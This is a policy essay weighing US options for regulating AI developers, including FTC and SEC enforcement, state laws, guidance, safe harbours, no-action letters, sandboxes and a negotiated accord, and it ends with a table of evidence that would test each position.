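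Existing law works fastest when the company settles. BlockFi had to stop selling its accounts the day the SEC announced its case, whereas the SEC's suit against Coinbase ended after 20 months without a final ruling. Legislatures can also act quickly. California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in September 2024, and a narrower one, SB 53, took effect 15 months later. Congress has been far slower on crypto, so speed is an argument for enforcement over a federal statute, but not clearly over state laws.

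The FTC's data-security cases are the best evidence on the role of technical expertise in enforcement. The agency could list a company's failings because security engineers already agreed on what counted as a mistake, whereas AI developers agree on much less. This suggests that AI may be better regulated by a specialist body that could revise its requirements as testing improves, such as the office New York is setting up under its RAISE Act. The FTC has few AI specialists, so a federal statute that simply gave it the job would not solve the problem.

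Large companies can often ignore a first FTC case, since it usually brings no fine. Ripple spent more than $150 million fighting the SEC, which suggests that legal costs do not push rich companies to settle either. But breaking state law can be expensive. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $18 billion with nearly every state. Existing state law is therefore a stronger deterrent than existing federal law.

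Khan would increase the pressure by holding executives personally responsible. Crypto provides a discouraging precedent. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain controls against money laundering, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. Florida's suit against Sam Altman does not have this weakness, because a president cannot pardon violations of state law.

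The biggest weakness of relying on federal enforcement seems to be that it may not last. The SEC dropped eight crypto suits within about a year of the change of president, and the FTC cancelled the Rytr order after only a year. According to ABC News, Khan said people should take reports of the current FTC investigation "with a huge grain of salt" because Ferguson has said that Trump alone decides what the agency does. A statute remains law after an election, but a president who controls the agency can decline to enforce it. The GENIUS Act's rule that licensed stablecoins are not securities is more durable because no agency has to enforce it. Safety duties do require enforcement, so a durable AI law would probably have to let states or private plaintiffs enforce it too.

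### Options between lawsuits and a statute

Guidance is the easiest alternative. TechFreedom wants the FTC to hold separate public workshops on unfair and on deceptive uses of AI, then publish a policy statement with examples from real cases. It also wants the FTC to revive closing letters, which explain why the agency decided not to bring a case. The FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness is a good model. The agency based it on decided cases, and it lasted because Congress later wrote its test into the statute.

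The FTC's 2026 draft on accuracy takes a different approach, since nearly all its examples are hypothetical. According to the FTC, Ferguson said public comments would help it write a policy that advanced Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) had warned in March that agency guidance cannot bind outsiders and that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law". The International Center for Law & Economics, which studies regulation, thinks the draft's short discussion of preemption could mislead companies and courts. EFF (2026) and two other advocacy groups fear that officials could use vague guidance for jawboning, or informal pressure on companies to change their models' output.

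A safe harbour is a promise not to charge companies that meet stated conditions. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* finds something close to one in the FTC's draft policy statement. A company would be protected if it told users about a competing goal, but the draft is not binding, so a later FTC could withdraw the protection.

Congress created a firmer safe harbour for children's privacy in 1998. Websites can comply by following an industry programme that the FTC has approved. This depends on the programme checking its members, and in 2021 the operator Aristotle International left after the FTC warned that its monitoring might be inadequate. A safe harbour can also take years to create without a willing majority at the agency. In crypto, Hester Peirce proposed one for new tokens in February 2020, but the SEC did not formally propose anything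 similar until August 2026.

No-action letters have already covered one AI product. In 2017 staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess borrowers, that they did not intend to recommend a fair-lending case against it. The company reported test results to the bureau, which said in 2019 that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at lower average interest rates. In 2022 Upstart asked to end the arrangement so it could change its model without waiting for the bureau to review the changes. A developer that updates its model every few months would soon run into the same problem. A letter about a company's testing process might last longer than one about a particular model.

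Dunstan and colleagues also recommend a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under relaxed rules while sharing data with officials. Fourteen states had sandboxes for various industries by 2025, and Utah had one for AI. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for waivers of federal rules if they reported the risks and the number of consumers involved. Brummer, Yadav and Zaring's *Regulation by Enforcement* also cites sandboxes as an example of agency innovation. Sandboxes suit AI products for medicine or banking, where detailed rules already exist. They are much less useful for a general chatbot, because there are few federal AI rules to waive and consumer-protection law may still apply.

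The September 2026 White House accord is an example of negotiated standards. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump suggested about ten people would join a committee to oversee it, and Amodei said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Khan dismissed the accord, calling self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure". Hanley and Rao also want structured safety talks until Washington provides better leadership, but without the antitrust exemption that Amodei requested.

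The FTC has enforced voluntary standards before, under an older privacy agreement. From 2000, American companies could promise to follow agreed principles when they moved personal data from Europe, and the FTC could treat a broken promise as deception. It brought its first cases in 2009 and had brought about 40 by 2015, when the EU's highest court struck down the agreement. Most of these cases concerned companies whose certification had lapsed, which is much easier to check than how a company handles data. The FTC could enforce the AI accord in the same way, and it would probably catch companies without an audit committee much sooner than companies with bad audits.

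### What would change each side's mind

These positions make different predictions, so some future events should count against each of them.

| Position | Evidence that should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Ferguson and Mufarrige: enforce existing law, no early rules | A developer causes serious harm after skipping basic precautions, but it had made no false promise and the FTC cannot find a violation |
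| Khan: existing law reaches dangerous releases and executives | Judges reject the 1934 theory for AI, or large developers lose cases and carry on as before |
| TechFreedom: duties are too unclear | Companies fight several cases in court and the rulings give consistent, usable standards |
| ACT: blame the people who misuse tools | Most serious incidents come from developers' own agents, or from customers the authorities cannot find |
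| Devlin-Brown and colleagues: the lack of a federal law leaves a patchwork | State cases end in similar requirements that companies can follow nationwide |
| Supporters of safety duties in a statute | Companies file the reports required by SB 53, but outside testers keep finding the dangers first |

The 2026 incidents already weaken ACT's position somewhat, but evidence against the other positions will take longer to emerge. A settlement with one or more developers is probably the most likely outcome of the FTC's current investigation, and it would persuade almost nobody. Ferguson could cite it as proof that existing law works, TechFreedom could add it to the list of untested consent orders, and supporters of a statute could point out that it came after the harm. They would learn much more from a contested case, because a judge would have to decide whether Section 5 covers inadequate safeguards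 when the developer has made no false promise.
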